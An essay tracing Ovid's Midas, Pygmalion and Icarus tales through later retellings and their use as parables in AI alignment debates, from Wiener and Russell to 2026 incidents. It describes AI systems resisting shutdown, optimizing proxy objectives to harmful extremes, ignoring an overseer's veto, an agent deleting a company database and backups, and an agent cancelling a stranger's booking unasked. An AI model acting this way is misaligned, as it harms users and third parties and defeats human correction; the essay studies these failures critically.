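# Midas, Pygmalion and Icarus: Ovid's Metamorphoses as a source of parables about AI

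## What Ovid wrote and what later tellers changed

The *Metamorphoses* is a Latin poem that Ovid completed around 8 CE. It has 15 books and, according to History Hit's *‘Pygmalion and Galatea’ by Jean-Léon Gérôme*, 11,995 lines, and it retells myths in which bodies change form. In most of these changes, people become animals, plants or lifeless things, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Changing Stories* (2017) points out, and the story often explains where a flower came from or how a god punished disrespect. For centuries Europeans took most of their classical mythology from Ovid. The classicist Richard Jenkyns warns in *Classical Literature* (2016) that this gives a misleading idea of ancient myth in general, because Ovid was doing something new when he treated the gods as "counters in a game".

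Three tales from Ovid's *Metamorphoses* now serve as parables about artificial intelligence. An AI system's *objective* is the goal or score that people build, train or tell it to pursue. *Value alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses King Midas to explain how a machine can achieve its objective without doing what people want. Other writers compare Pygmalion's statue to film robots and chatbots, and people cite Icarus in arguments about ambition and caution. Some of what people remember of these tales, though, comes from other tellers.

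### Midas

In Book 11 of the *Metamorphoses* (lines 90–145 of the Latin), some country people in Phrygia, in what is now Turkey, catch an old drunk and bring him to their king, Midas. The drunk is Silenus, foster-father of Bacchus, the god of wine. Midas recognizes him from the god's rites, feasts him for ten days and nights, and then takes him back to Bacchus. Bacchus is so pleased that he lets the king choose his own reward. In Brookes More's 1922 translation, this is "a welcome offer, but it led to harm".

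Midas answers, *effice, quicquid corpore contigero, fulvum vertatur in aurum* (102–103), literally "bring it about that whatever I touch with my body turns to tawny gold". More's translation leaves out *corpore*, "with my body", and so does the English version that Pantheon Poets print beside the Latin in *The Midas touch*. The omission matters because *corpore* extends the wish to lips and teeth as well as hands. Midas asks for no exceptions and no way of stopping. Bacchus grants the wish and is "sorry Midas had not asked for better" (105), but he gives no warning and offers no second choice.

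Midas goes away happy and "glories in his misfortune" (106). He tries the gift on a twig, a stone, a clod of earth, some ears of wheat, an apple, the doorposts and the water he washes in, and it works every time. Ovid gives these successes about a dozen lines before the servants bring in a meal. Then the bread goes stiff in the king's hand, the meat turns to a sheet of gold between his teeth, and the wine and water run into his mouth as liquid metal (121–126). He is now "rich and wretched", in More's phrase, and hates what he has just prayed for (127–128).

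Midas lifts his arms, admits he has done wrong, and begs Bacchus to save him from "this curse that looked so fair". Bacchus cancels the gift because Midas has confessed, and sends him up the river Pactolus, which flows past Sardis, to put his head and body under at the spring. The power passes from Midas into the water, and Ovid says this is why there is gold in the river's fields to this day (134–145). Ovid does not say whether the twig and the doorposts changed back. In the next episode Midas, who has given up riches but is no wiser, prefers Pan's pipes to Apollo's lyre, and Apollo gives him donkey's ears.

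Ovid's Midas suffers through one meal and escapes. More than three centuries earlier, Aristotle had used the fable in *Politics* (Book 1, chapter 9) without the escape. He uses Midas to argue that money is not the same thing as wealth, since a man with plenty of it may still "perish with hunger". Aristotle never narrates a death, but he mentions no confession or river either, and the comparison only works if Midas starves or is about to. Anyone who has the king die of hunger is following Aristotle's version. The later Roman mythographer Hyginus, quoted in Theoi's *Midas* collection of ancient passages, agrees with Ovid. His Midas is tormented by hunger, begs, bathes, and loses the gift.

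The daughter who turns to gold appears in neither ancient version. Nathaniel Hawthorne invented her for a children's book, *A Wonder-Book for Girls and Boys*. In a letter of 23 May 1851, reprinted in a later edition, he put Midas first on his list of subjects for the book. The narrator of his Midas story, *The Golden Touch*, introduces a little girl "whom nobody but myself ever heard of" and names her Marygold because he likes odd names.

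Ancient writers did sometimes give Midas a child. In a tale attributed to Plutarch, also in Theoi's collection, a chasm opens in a Phrygian city and an oracle tells Midas to throw in his most precious possession. He throws in gold and silver, and nothing happens. His son Anchyrus reasons that nothing is more precious than a human life and rides his horse into the chasm, which then closes. The story is about a king who misjudges what is valuable, but the golden touch does not kill the boy.

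Besides changing the cast, Hawthorne makes Midas "fonder of gold than of anything else in the world" from the start, whereas Ovid gives the king no such history. (In More's translation he has a "grasping mind" once the gift is working, but the Latin there means only that he can scarcely grasp his own hopes.) The greed is older than Hawthorne, since Aristotle already blames an "insatiable wish". The conversation beforehand does seem to be new. Hawthorne's mysterious stranger asks the king, "are you quite sure that this will satisfy you?", and then whether he will ever regret it, while Ovid's god asks nothing.

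Hunger does not persuade Hawthorne's Midas to give up the golden touch. Faced with a golden trout and a mouthful of hot metal, he still decides that giving it up for a breakfast would be "quite too dear". He changes his mind only when he kisses his daughter, Marygold, and she hardens in his arms. The remedy is far more generous than Ovid's. The king sprinkles his daughter and the roses with river water and they all come back to life, with only a golden tinge left in the girl's hair. Hawthorne moves the harm onto someone who wished for nothing and then undoes it, whereas in Ovid only Midas suffers from his wish.

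Everyday English has moved even further from Ovid, since having "the Midas touch" now just means being good at making money. Feminae Romanae's *Midas (XI.90-145)* remarks that the phrase keeps none of Ovid's disapproval.

### Pygmalion

Pygmalion's story (10.243–297) is a song within the poem, sung by Orpheus, a musician who has lost his wife Eurydice twice. So the low opinion of women at the start comes from a bereaved character and may not be Ovid's own. Orpheus has just told of the Propoetides, women who denied that Venus was a goddess (238–242). In her anger, Venus made them the first prostitutes, and as they lost their shame they hardened into stone "with slight difference", in a literal English translation. Pygmalion has watched them. In Anthony S. Kline's translation, *Pygmalion in Ovid*, he is "offended by the failings that nature gave the female heart" and lives without a wife.

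Meanwhile Pygmalion carves a woman out of white ivory, more beautiful than any woman born, and falls in love with his own work. Orpheus sings that you would think she was alive and that only modesty kept her from moving, so well does "art hide his art" (252). The Latin verb is *latet*, "lies hidden", so the skill leaves no sign of itself. Sententiae Antiquae's *First Love* translates the phrase as "That's how much art his art contains", which loses the idea of hiding. That idea matters because the hidden skill fools the sculptor himself. He will not admit that the figure is ivory. He kisses it and believes that it kisses him back, worries about bruising it, brings it shells, little birds and amber, dresses it, and lays its head on a soft pillow "as if it could feel".

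At the festival of Venus, Pygmalion makes an offering and prays for a wife. He does not dare to say "the girl of ivory", so he asks for "one like my ivory girl" (274–276). Venus, who is there in person, "knew what the prayer meant". She gives him what he was too shy to ask for, whereas Bacchus gave Midas exactly what he said.

Pygmalion goes home and kisses the statue, and it feels warm. The ivory gives under his fingers like beeswax softening in the sun (283–286). Afraid of being wrong, he keeps touching it until he feels a pulse. She feels his kisses, blushes, raises her eyes to the light and "saw both her lover and the sky" (292–294). Venus attends the wedding, and nine months later the couple have a child, Paphos, who is a son in Kline's translation and a daughter in Rolfe Humphries's of 1961.

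Ovid gives Pygmalion's statue no name, and she never speaks. Her blush and bashful look are the only evidence of what she feels, and nobody asks her about the marriage. The Eclectic Light Company observes that the tale also reverses the poem's usual pattern, because a lifeless thing becomes a person. The reversal is easy to notice because the tale comes straight after one in which women turn to stone.

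Ovid's version of the Pygmalion story is the oldest full one to survive, but it was not the first. The Greek author Philostephanus had told the story in a book on Cyprus, now lost, whose account two early Christian writers report. Clement of Alexandria, in *Exhortation to the Heathen*, says that Pygmalion fell in love with an ivory statue of a nude Aphrodite (the Greek Venus) and embraced it. Arnobius, writing around 300 CE, makes Pygmalion king of Cyprus and says that he took the statue to bed as though it were his wife. He also says that the Cypriots had held the statue holy since ancient times, so Pygmalion had not carved it. The statue does not come to life in either account.

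Clement and Arnobius both wanted to make the worship of statues look ridiculous, so they had little reason to pass on a miracle if Philostephanus told one. Arnobius also probably knew Clement's book, so they may not be independent witnesses. But if they report Philostephanus fairly, the carving and the happy ending could well be Ovid's own. The older story was about a man fooled by a statue, and Clement draws the moral that "art is powerful, but it cannot deceive reason".

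Galatea is a later name for Pygmalion's statue, and it became settled only in the eighteenth century. Reid's *Pygmalion*, an entry in a reference guide to myth in the arts, calls the name postclassical. Schmitzer's *Pygmalions Traum* (2020) refers to scholars who have found it before Jean-Jacques Rousseau, but gives Rousseau the decisive part in its later use. History Hit uses the name even when summarising Ovid.

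Besides naming the statue, Rousseau made her speak. In *Pygmalion, scène lyrique*, a short stage piece he wrote in 1762, the marble statue climbs down from the pedestal by herself and begins to work out where she ends and the world begins. She touches her own body and says "Me". She touches a block of marble and says that this is no longer her. Then she lays a hand on Pygmalion and sighs, "Ah! me again". Rousseau's sculptor is an artist who fears that his talent has gone, rather than a man driven into his studio by wicked women, and he confesses, looking at the statue, that he adores himself in what he has made. Ovid's bride is silent, so a version of Pygmalion's creation that speaks or knows itself is closer to Rousseau than to the *Metamorphoses*.

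### Daedalus and Icarus

Daedalus is a builder and inventor who works for Minos, king of Crete. He has already built the Labyrinth for the king, to hide a monster called the Minotaur. In More's version of Book 8, the maze is so intricate that Daedalus himself could hardly find his way back out. When the story of the wings begins (8.183), he hates Crete and wants to go home, but the sea shuts him in. He says that Minos may own everything else but does not own the air (187), so he turns his mind to "arts unknown" (188).

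Daedalus lays out feathers in order of length, like the reeds of pan-pipes, ties them at the middle with thread, fixes them at the base with wax, and bends them into the curve of a bird's wing. His son Icarus, unaware that he is playing with what will kill him, gets in the way by chasing loose feathers and squashing the wax with his thumb (195–200).

Daedalus tests his own wings first, then tells Icarus to "take the middle way" (203–206). If the boy flies too low, the water will weigh the feathers down, and if he flies too high, the sun will scorch them. He must follow his father rather than steer by the stars. The old man's hands shake as he fits the boy's wings. A fisherman, a shepherd and a ploughman look up at the pair in flight and take them for gods. Somewhere past the island of Samos, Icarus begins to enjoy himself, leaves his father and climbs, "drawn by desire for the heavens" (223–225).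 The wax melts and he falls into the sea, calling for his father. Daedalus finds feathers on the waves and curses his "inventions" (234).

Those last two phrases come from Kline's translation, which a Dartmouth site prints as *Ovid's Icarus*. More's translation has "the foolish Icarus", who is "bold in vanity". The Latin describes the flight as bold but has no word there for foolishness or vanity, so part of the familiar lesson about pride comes from the translator. Jenkyns thinks that Ovid raises the possibility of a moral about disobedience or flying too high, then drops it. On this reading, Icarus is an innocent child, and his longing for the sky is "sheer glorious aspiration". That seems right about the boy, but it dismisses the father's advice a little too quickly. His warning against flying too low or too high is sound engineering, and Icarus dies because he ignores the part about flying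 too high.

Many people never read the episode after Icarus's burial (236–259), because the usual extract ends there. Ashwin Reddy's line-by-line translation covers only lines 183–235, and Pantheon Poets' *Daedalus and Icarus* stops at the same point. In the next lines, a partridge watches from an oak as Daedalus buries his son, and whistles with delight. The bird was once Daedalus's nephew, Perdix, whose mother had sent him to Daedalus as a pupil. The boy made the first saw by copying a fish's backbone in iron, and the first compass by joining two iron arms at a hinge. Daedalus, out of envy, threw him off Minerva's temple and claimed he had fallen. Jenkyns calls this a murder, but in Ovid the attempt fails because Minerva catches the boy in mid-air and turns him into a bird. The partridge has kept close to the ground ever since, because it remembers the fall.

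## Midas as a warning about wrongly stated objectives

AI researchers use Midas far more than Pygmalion or Icarus, in large part because of Stuart Russell, who teaches computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell uses the term *King Midas problem* for cases where a machine does harm by fully achieving a wrongly stated objective. The worry predates the name, and Russell takes it from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who lectured on automation in Chicago in December 1959 and published the lecture in *Science* in May 1960.

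### Wiener's warning

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the view, comforting to many people at the time, that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody put it in. Programs that learned checkers could already outplay the people who had written them after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener was more concerned about speed, because people may not work out what a machine is doing and object to it until the damage is done. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points but lose the country if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted.

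Wiener compared such machines to the magic in stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a consolation payment after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for us to interfere, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

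Wiener does not mention Midas. Russell made that connection, and his slides for the talk *AI: The Story So Far* put the king's name directly under Wiener's sentence. Russell's quotation omits the words about speed and irrevocability, which add a condition to the warning, that a bad purpose is most dangerous when nobody can step in. Russell accepts this condition. In BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, he writes that people could always reset a stupid machine and try again, but probably won't have this option with a machine more capable than its designers.

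### Why leaving things out does harm

Russell (2014) gives the technical version of the claim in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge. If a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad. Russell compares this to King Midas and to tales about genies, in which people get what they literally asked for instead of what they wanted.

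This happens because of trade-offs. Suppose a delivery firm's planning software minimizes delivery time and nothing else. Fuel and the drivers' sleep do not count towards the score, so the software will sacrifice any amount of either to save a second. A variable that does not trade off against delivery time, such as the colour of the vans, stays as it was, which is why Russell says "often" and not "always".

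The roboticist Rodney Brooks finds it impossible that a program could be smart enough to subvert human society to achieve a goal people gave it, without understanding the trouble it was causing them. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replies that the machine may understand the trouble perfectly well. If the objective leaves the trouble out, understanding it does not change which plan scores best. This seems to me the strongest step in Russell's case, since it does not require the machine to be malicious or stupid.

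The same article explains why Russell expects a machine with a fixed objective to resist its off-switch. A machine cannot achieve its objective once it is switched off, so almost any plan will include preventing that, whether or not the machine has anything like a wish to live. Russell also does not think that drafting the objective more carefully will solve the problem. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) summarizes his view that nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, adds that this is why the third wish to a genie is always to undo the first two.

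In Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), Midas cannot undo his wish. According to a review on the site AI and Faith, he turns his food, drink and family to gold and dies "in misery and starvation". The starvation matches Aristotle's version, and the loss of the family expands on Hawthorne's, in which Midas turns his daughter to gold. In Ovid, Bacchus takes the gift back as soon as Midas begs, so he only misses a meal. If AI systems were as easy to stop as Bacchus's gift, a wrongly stated objective would be a nuisance that people could correct. Russell's warning therefore depends on the fatal ending. Since the myth can be told either way, he has to support that ending with his argument that AI systems may be hard to switch off.

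### Gold, food and a theorem

Pursuing an objective can help at first and harm later, as a made-up example shows. Midas has 100 units to divide between gold, *g*, and food, 100 − *g*. His wellbeing is √*g* + √(100 − *g*), so he values both, and each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. His machine's objective is "more gold".

| Gold | Food | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
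| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Starting from 20 units of gold, the machine makes Midas better off until he has 50. Every unit after that makes him worse off, though the machine's score keeps rising. Anyone who checked on him early would have thought the objective was working well, much as Ovid's Midas thought his wish was when he turned a twig and an apple to gold.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this kind of story into a general model. It opens with Midas starving to death because his wish stated only part of what he wanted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell both worked at the Berkeley centre that Russell directs. Their paper is theoretical, with no experiments on real AI systems, and predates the release of ChatGPT by nearly two years.

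In the model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. The person can act only through a robot. The robot pursues a *proxy objective*, a stated goal that stands in for what the person wants but covers only *J* of the attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*. It raises its proxy score as far as resources allow.

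Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were above that minimum, the robot could trade a little of it for more of something in the proxy and score higher, so it would not have settled. This alone need not be disastrous, because the lowest possible value might be tolerable.

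Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any fixed proxy for long enough drives the person's utility below any given level, regardless of which attributes the designer picked or which algorithm the robot runs. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for any given level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact.) This holds, for example, when attributes contribute separately to wellbeing, each uses up resources at no less than some minimum rate, and the benefit per unit of resource keeps shrinking towards zero. The second condition is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough.

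The outcome in the table above does not get that bad, because wellbeing stops falling at 10, when food reaches zero. The square roots also understate the harm of starvation, since they make a starving king with 100 units of gold exactly as well off as a well-fed one with none. If Midas's wellbeing is instead ln *g* + ln(100 − *g*), using natural logarithms, it still peaks at an even split, at about 7.8, but it falls to 0 when he has a hundredth of a unit of food left and keeps falling without limit as that runs out. If we count the logarithms as the two attributes, this version meets the theorem's conditions. So the alarming result depends on how bad things get when the forgotten attribute runs short, which people can argue about in any real case.

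Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies. One, *impact minimization*, requires the robot to leave everything outside its proxy as it found it, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the robot then has to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard. The rule can also be very cautious. If Midas starts with 20 units of gold and the robot may not touch his 80 units of food, it can do nothing for him.

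The other remedy is interaction, in which the person checks the results at regular intervals and then changes the proxy or switches the robot off. This does not help against a robot that may waste resources, because it could destroy a huge amount of something valuable for a tiny gain before anyone checked. The person's safest choice is then to switch it off at once and get nothing. But if the robot gives up resources only when doing so improves its proxy, the person can do better by naming the attributes that matter most at the moment. When Midas has 20 units of gold, another unit of gold is worth about twice as much as a unit of food, so "more gold" is a good instruction for now. At 50 units of gold, the two are worth the same, so he should tell the robot to stop.

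The guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react and does not get in the way of their corrections. The first condition formalizes Wiener's worry about speed. In the model, combining interaction with impact minimization does better still and leads to the best available state, provided that the problem has no misleading local peaks and the person always knows which attributes currently matter most and least.

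### A machine that asks first

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, he described a two-player game called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. One player is a person, and the other is a robot whose only purpose is to satisfy that person's preferences. The robot does not know what the preferences are and has to learn them by watching the person. If the person makes coffee every morning, the robot should infer that coffee matters to them and start making it.

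"What we ask for is evidence for what we really want," Russell told Conn (2016) in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, "but it's not ground truth". When Midas asks for everything to turn to gold, the robot should conclude that he likes gold very much, but not that he has stopped needing to eat, because everything else it has observed about people counts against that. Russell's robot would therefore ask whether Midas meant to include his food, drink and relatives, and suggest that he point at a thing and say a magic word when he wants it turned to gold.

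The same uncertainty can make a robot accept being switched off. Russell and his colleagues studied a game in which a robot can either announce its plan, which gives a person the chance to switch it off, or go ahead without asking. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth +10 to Midas and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the robot waits, and Midas allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, the average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Waiting is worth 2 more because Midas's veto removes the expected loss of 0.1 × 20. A robot that was certain of the +10 would gain nothing by waiting, and if there were any chance of Midas switching it off by mistake, it would do better to go ahead.

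This argument depends heavily on Midas's judgement. Suppose he always stops bad plans but also stops a quarter of the good ones. Waiting is now worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 = 6.75, less than the 7 from going ahead, so the robot does better by ignoring him. If he instead approves every plan, waiting is also worth 7, and the switch protects nobody. Ovid's Midas is close to this second case, since he was delighted with the gift until he tried to eat. The robot's question about food would have helped him more than the switch, because he would have learned what he was choosing.

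The argument also assumes that the robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, that it gives some weight to the possibility that its plan is bad, and that Midas hears about the plan in time to stop it. Russell acknowledges that much remains to be solved. In BBC Science Focus he assumes only that people act "roughly" on their preferences, and notes that a machine watching a chess player blunder should not infer that the player wanted to lose. To avoid that mistake, it needs a good account of how people make decisions, which nobody has. People's preferences also change, and it might be easier for a machine to change them than to satisfy them. When a machine serves many people, it is unclear whose preferences should come first. Russell imagines a robot that leaves its hungry owner without dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently.

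### The tale in current use

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) retells the story of Midas while arguing against building highly capable AI agents. In its version, Midas turns both his food and his daughter to gold, so the daughter, Hawthorne's addition, now appears in the technical literature as part of the Greek myth. The paper argues that a foolproof description of unacceptable behaviour might have to spell out an exponentially large number of cases, which nobody can do. It therefore gives up on complete guarantees and points to aviation, where regulators keep the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion flight hours. It concedes that nobody is close to measuring AI's risks that precisely.

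Bengio and colleagues extend the point to formal safety specifications. Some researchers hope to prove mathematically that an AI system conforms to a written definition of safety. Even a flawless proof can leave people exposed, because it covers only what the definition covers. Bacchus's gift would pass a formal check against Midas's wish. Bengio and colleagues instead propose a separate AI system that acts as a guardrail. It considers several plausible readings of the safety rules and blocks an action if the probability of violating any of them is too high. Like Russell's robot, this guardrail treats the words as uncertain evidence of what people meant, but it blocks actions that Russell's robot would ask about.

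The same paper also describes a failure that Midas does not illustrate, because the objective was stated correctly. Researchers trained an agent in a video game and rewarded it only for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses "King Midas problem" a little differently, to mean the difficulty of stating human values fully enough for a machine. He connects it with *reward hacking*, which is scoring well on a task's measure without achieving the task's purpose. Teachers do something similar when they drill pupils for a test instead of teaching the subject. But Heylighen rejects Russell's larger fear, at least for language models, because he thinks they absorb unstated human values from their training text.

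By December 2026 the phrase had reached general readers. Walsh and Osborne's *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, published in Live Science, is an excerpt from *God AI*, a book by the AI researcher Toby Walsh. The magazine's summary describes the problem as a poorly thought-out prompt that leads an advanced AI to potentially disastrous results. In this version the user who types a request makes the mistake, rather than the designer who builds in an objective. This is closer to Ovid, whose king speaks his wish aloud. According to The Point's review of the book, *Build God, then we'll talk* (2026), Walsh expects smarter-than-human AI, probably within this lifetime, and takes the risk of extinction seriously.

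Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* applies the tale to anyone who gives a task to an AI agent, because nobody can list every restriction in advance. It says the story is about both greed and language. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang objects that it is only about greed. The *genie coefficient*, proposed in 2026, is meant to test for the language problem by measuring the gap between what a user reasonably meant and what an AI agent did.

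## Is the Midas comparison right?

Some critics of the Midas comparison think Russell has the moral wrong, because Midas suffers for his greed, not his careless wording. Others doubt his prediction about AI, arguing that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would surely understand what we meant.

### Greed or wording

Ted Chiang made the complaint about greed in *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, published in the *New Yorker* in May 2023. He names Russell and objects that the point of the tale is that "greed will destroy you" and that people who chase wealth lose everything important. He thinks anyone who takes it as a lesson in phrasing wishes very carefully has missed the point.

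Chiang would rather compare AI to a management consultancy such as McKinsey. Purdue Pharma hired McKinsey to work out how to sell more OxyContin, an addictive painkiller, during the opioid epidemic. McKinsey understood that Purdue wanted more sales, and other people were harmed as a result. A machine could therefore do exactly what its owner wants and still cause the kind of harm that worries Chiang.

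In *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) calls this essay "excellent". But in September 2026 he and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan published an article in Lawfare, reprinted on Schneier on Security, that amounts to a reply, though it never mentions Chiang. They read the Midas tale as a story about language as well as greed, and they stress that the gods did not trick Midas. They also find hubris in such tales, meaning the belief that you can control the world by describing what you want and leaving powerful forces to work out the rest.

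In her essay *The Midas Machine*, the philosopher Katalin Balog likewise finds more than one lesson in the story. She reads it as a story about both misaligned goals and the pointlessness of pursuing anything without limit. Wording the wish more carefully would not fix the second problem, because even if Midas exempted his food, drink and family, no amount of gold would be enough for him.

Ovid's comments mostly support Chiang. When Bacchus grants the wish, he is sorry that Midas did not ask for *meliora*, "better things", so he regrets what Midas chose rather than how he worded it. Midas's later behaviour also fits this reading. If he had only worded his wish badly, he would presumably have asked to reword it, for example so that he could make gold only on command. Instead he asks to be rid of the gift altogether, and afterwards he hates wealth and keeps away from it.

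It is harder to say which reading the rescue supports. Midas has to admit that he did wrong, which suits a moral fault better than a slip of the tongue. But his greed does not destroy him, and he misses only one meal. To have greed destroy Midas, Chiang needs Aristotle's version, in which the king starves, since even Hawthorne gives Midas his daughter back. (Raghavan and Schneier also depart from Ovid, with a Midas who turns his daughter to gold in one essay and starves in another.) Ovid's Midas also stays foolish after he loses his greed, and his next bad judgement earns him donkey's ears. This suggests that he is bad at working out what is worth wanting, and that greed was only one sign of it.

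Still, the plot depends on how Midas worded his wish. If he had greedily asked for a palace full of gold, he could have eaten his dinner. He goes hungry because he asked that whatever his body touched turn to gold. Greed led him to make the wish, but it hurt him because of how he worded it, so the two readings are more compatible than Chiang suggests.

Ovid doesn't settle which of these matters more for AI, but showing the result to the person who gave the instruction would help in any particular case. If they are horrified, the harm came from the gap between what they said and what they wanted, as Russell fears. If they are delighted and somebody else is harmed, the case is the kind Chiang describes. The difference matters for remedies. A robot that carefully learns what its owner wants, as Russell proposes, would have saved Midas, but the same robot working only for Purdue would have sold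 more OxyContin, unless its designers also made it give weight to what everyone else wants.

### Understanding and caring

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, rejects the prediction itself. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he discusses King Midas and standard modern examples, such as an AI that floods a town because somebody told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they require two unlikely things. People must be gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and the AI must be brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains yet stupid enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Pinker considers working out what a speaker means in context to be part of intelligence,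 so he thinks engineers could not build a superb intelligence and forget to include this ability.

Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, repeats the argument and adds that such fears overlook the norms and institutions through which societies correct their technology. Pinker (2019), in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, also tries to use Russell's work in support. He notes that Russell lists five ways in which people will manage the risks, and thinks these show that the fears were ill-conceived. That does not follow, because a fear can be well founded even when there are ways to manage the risk, as with the fear that a bridge will collapse.

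The bigger problem for Pinker is his own claim, a few paragraphs before he gets to Midas, that goals are separate from intelligence. Arguing against the idea that robots will want to conquer us, he writes, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." If so, being smart is also not the same as wanting to do what the speaker meant, and Russell made much the same point in reply to Rodney Brooks. Ovid's Bacchus, for example, knows that the gift is a bad one and is even sorry about it, but he grants it anyway.

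Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have built much of their case on this gap. In Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More Fantasia Than Terminator*, Soares rejects the hope that a highly intelligent AI will turn out friendly by luck, and thinks people have to make it friendly. Yudkowsky often compares the problem to evolution and contraception. Natural selection gave people a sex drive because sex led to children. People now understand this and use contraception anyway, because knowing why they have a drive does not oblige them to serve its original function.

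The distinction caused a long argument on the forum LessWrong in October 2023. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people in ordinary cases. He thought this counted against older arguments, including Yudkowsky's and Soares's, that human values would be extremely hard to specify in a form a machine could use, since a developer might simply use such a model's judgments as the objective for another system. Barnett did not claim that Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted AI would fail to understand people. Yudkowsky answered that the hard part had always been getting human values into what a machine prefers, rather than into what it can predict.

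Barnett's point makes the problem smaller. Midas would have been far safer if Bacchus had first checked the wish with someone who understood that Midas would still need to eat. But a model's judgments are still a proxy objective. A model that judges ordinary cases well may judge badly when a powerful system searches through millions of strange plans for the one that scores highest, and a developer who relies on its judgments is taking that risk.

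Raghavan and Schneier, in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, are less sure that AI understands what people mean. They think it has not yet learned to grasp the huge unstated context that makes a request sensible. They borrow a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. An AI agent asked for coffee might buy a coffee plantation, whereas a friend would know, without being told, not to bring a bag of raw beans or snatch a stranger's cup.

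These three views imply different futures. If Pinker is right, harmful surprises should become rarer as AI gets more capable. Raghavan and Schneier also expect improvement, but only if somebody measures the problem and pushes companies to fix it. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, the misunderstandings should disappear but some of the harm should continue, because the machine will know exactly what people would object to and do it anyway.

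### What went wrong in 2026

Several incidents from 2026 bear on this. An incident counts as "misunderstanding" if the agent could not tell that its user would object, and as "disregard" if it could tell and went ahead.

In April an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the cloud provider's system let the same command wipe the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Raghavan and Schneier write that the agent was trying to solve a problem it had hit in a routine task. No reasonable reading of that task includes destroying the company's data, so the request was hardly the problem. The agent may not have realized what the command would delete, which would be a mistake about the computer system and not about what anyone wanted.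 Or it may have realized and carried on, so the deletion is not clearly a case of either misunderstanding or disregard.

The gym booking incident was smaller than the usual summary suggests. An Australian man called Andrew, who had an agent book his gym classes, was fourth on the waiting list for one of them and asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes a news report in which the agent replied that it had tried cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, "and it actually went through", so Andrew was now third. The Lawfare article says the agent got someone into a full class by cancelling other people's reservations, but according to the reply Schneier quotes, it removed one person from a waiting list and Andrew still had no place.

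The day after the story broke, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency published a notice pointing out that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it (ASD, 2026). The agency treats the case as *specification gaming*, its term for finding a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

Andrew asked a question, and the agent took it as permission to experiment on a stranger, then openly reported the result as if he would be pleased. It seems more likely to have misunderstood Andrew's wishes than to have disregarded them, though an indifferent agent could have sent the same message. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the original booking request as innocuous. The follow-up was a little less so, because moving to the top of the waiting list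 meant pushing three other people down. Chiang's argument could fairly apply to part of this case. All of this assumes that the story is true. Andrew has taken down his blog post about it, and some of Schneier's readers doubt that it happened.

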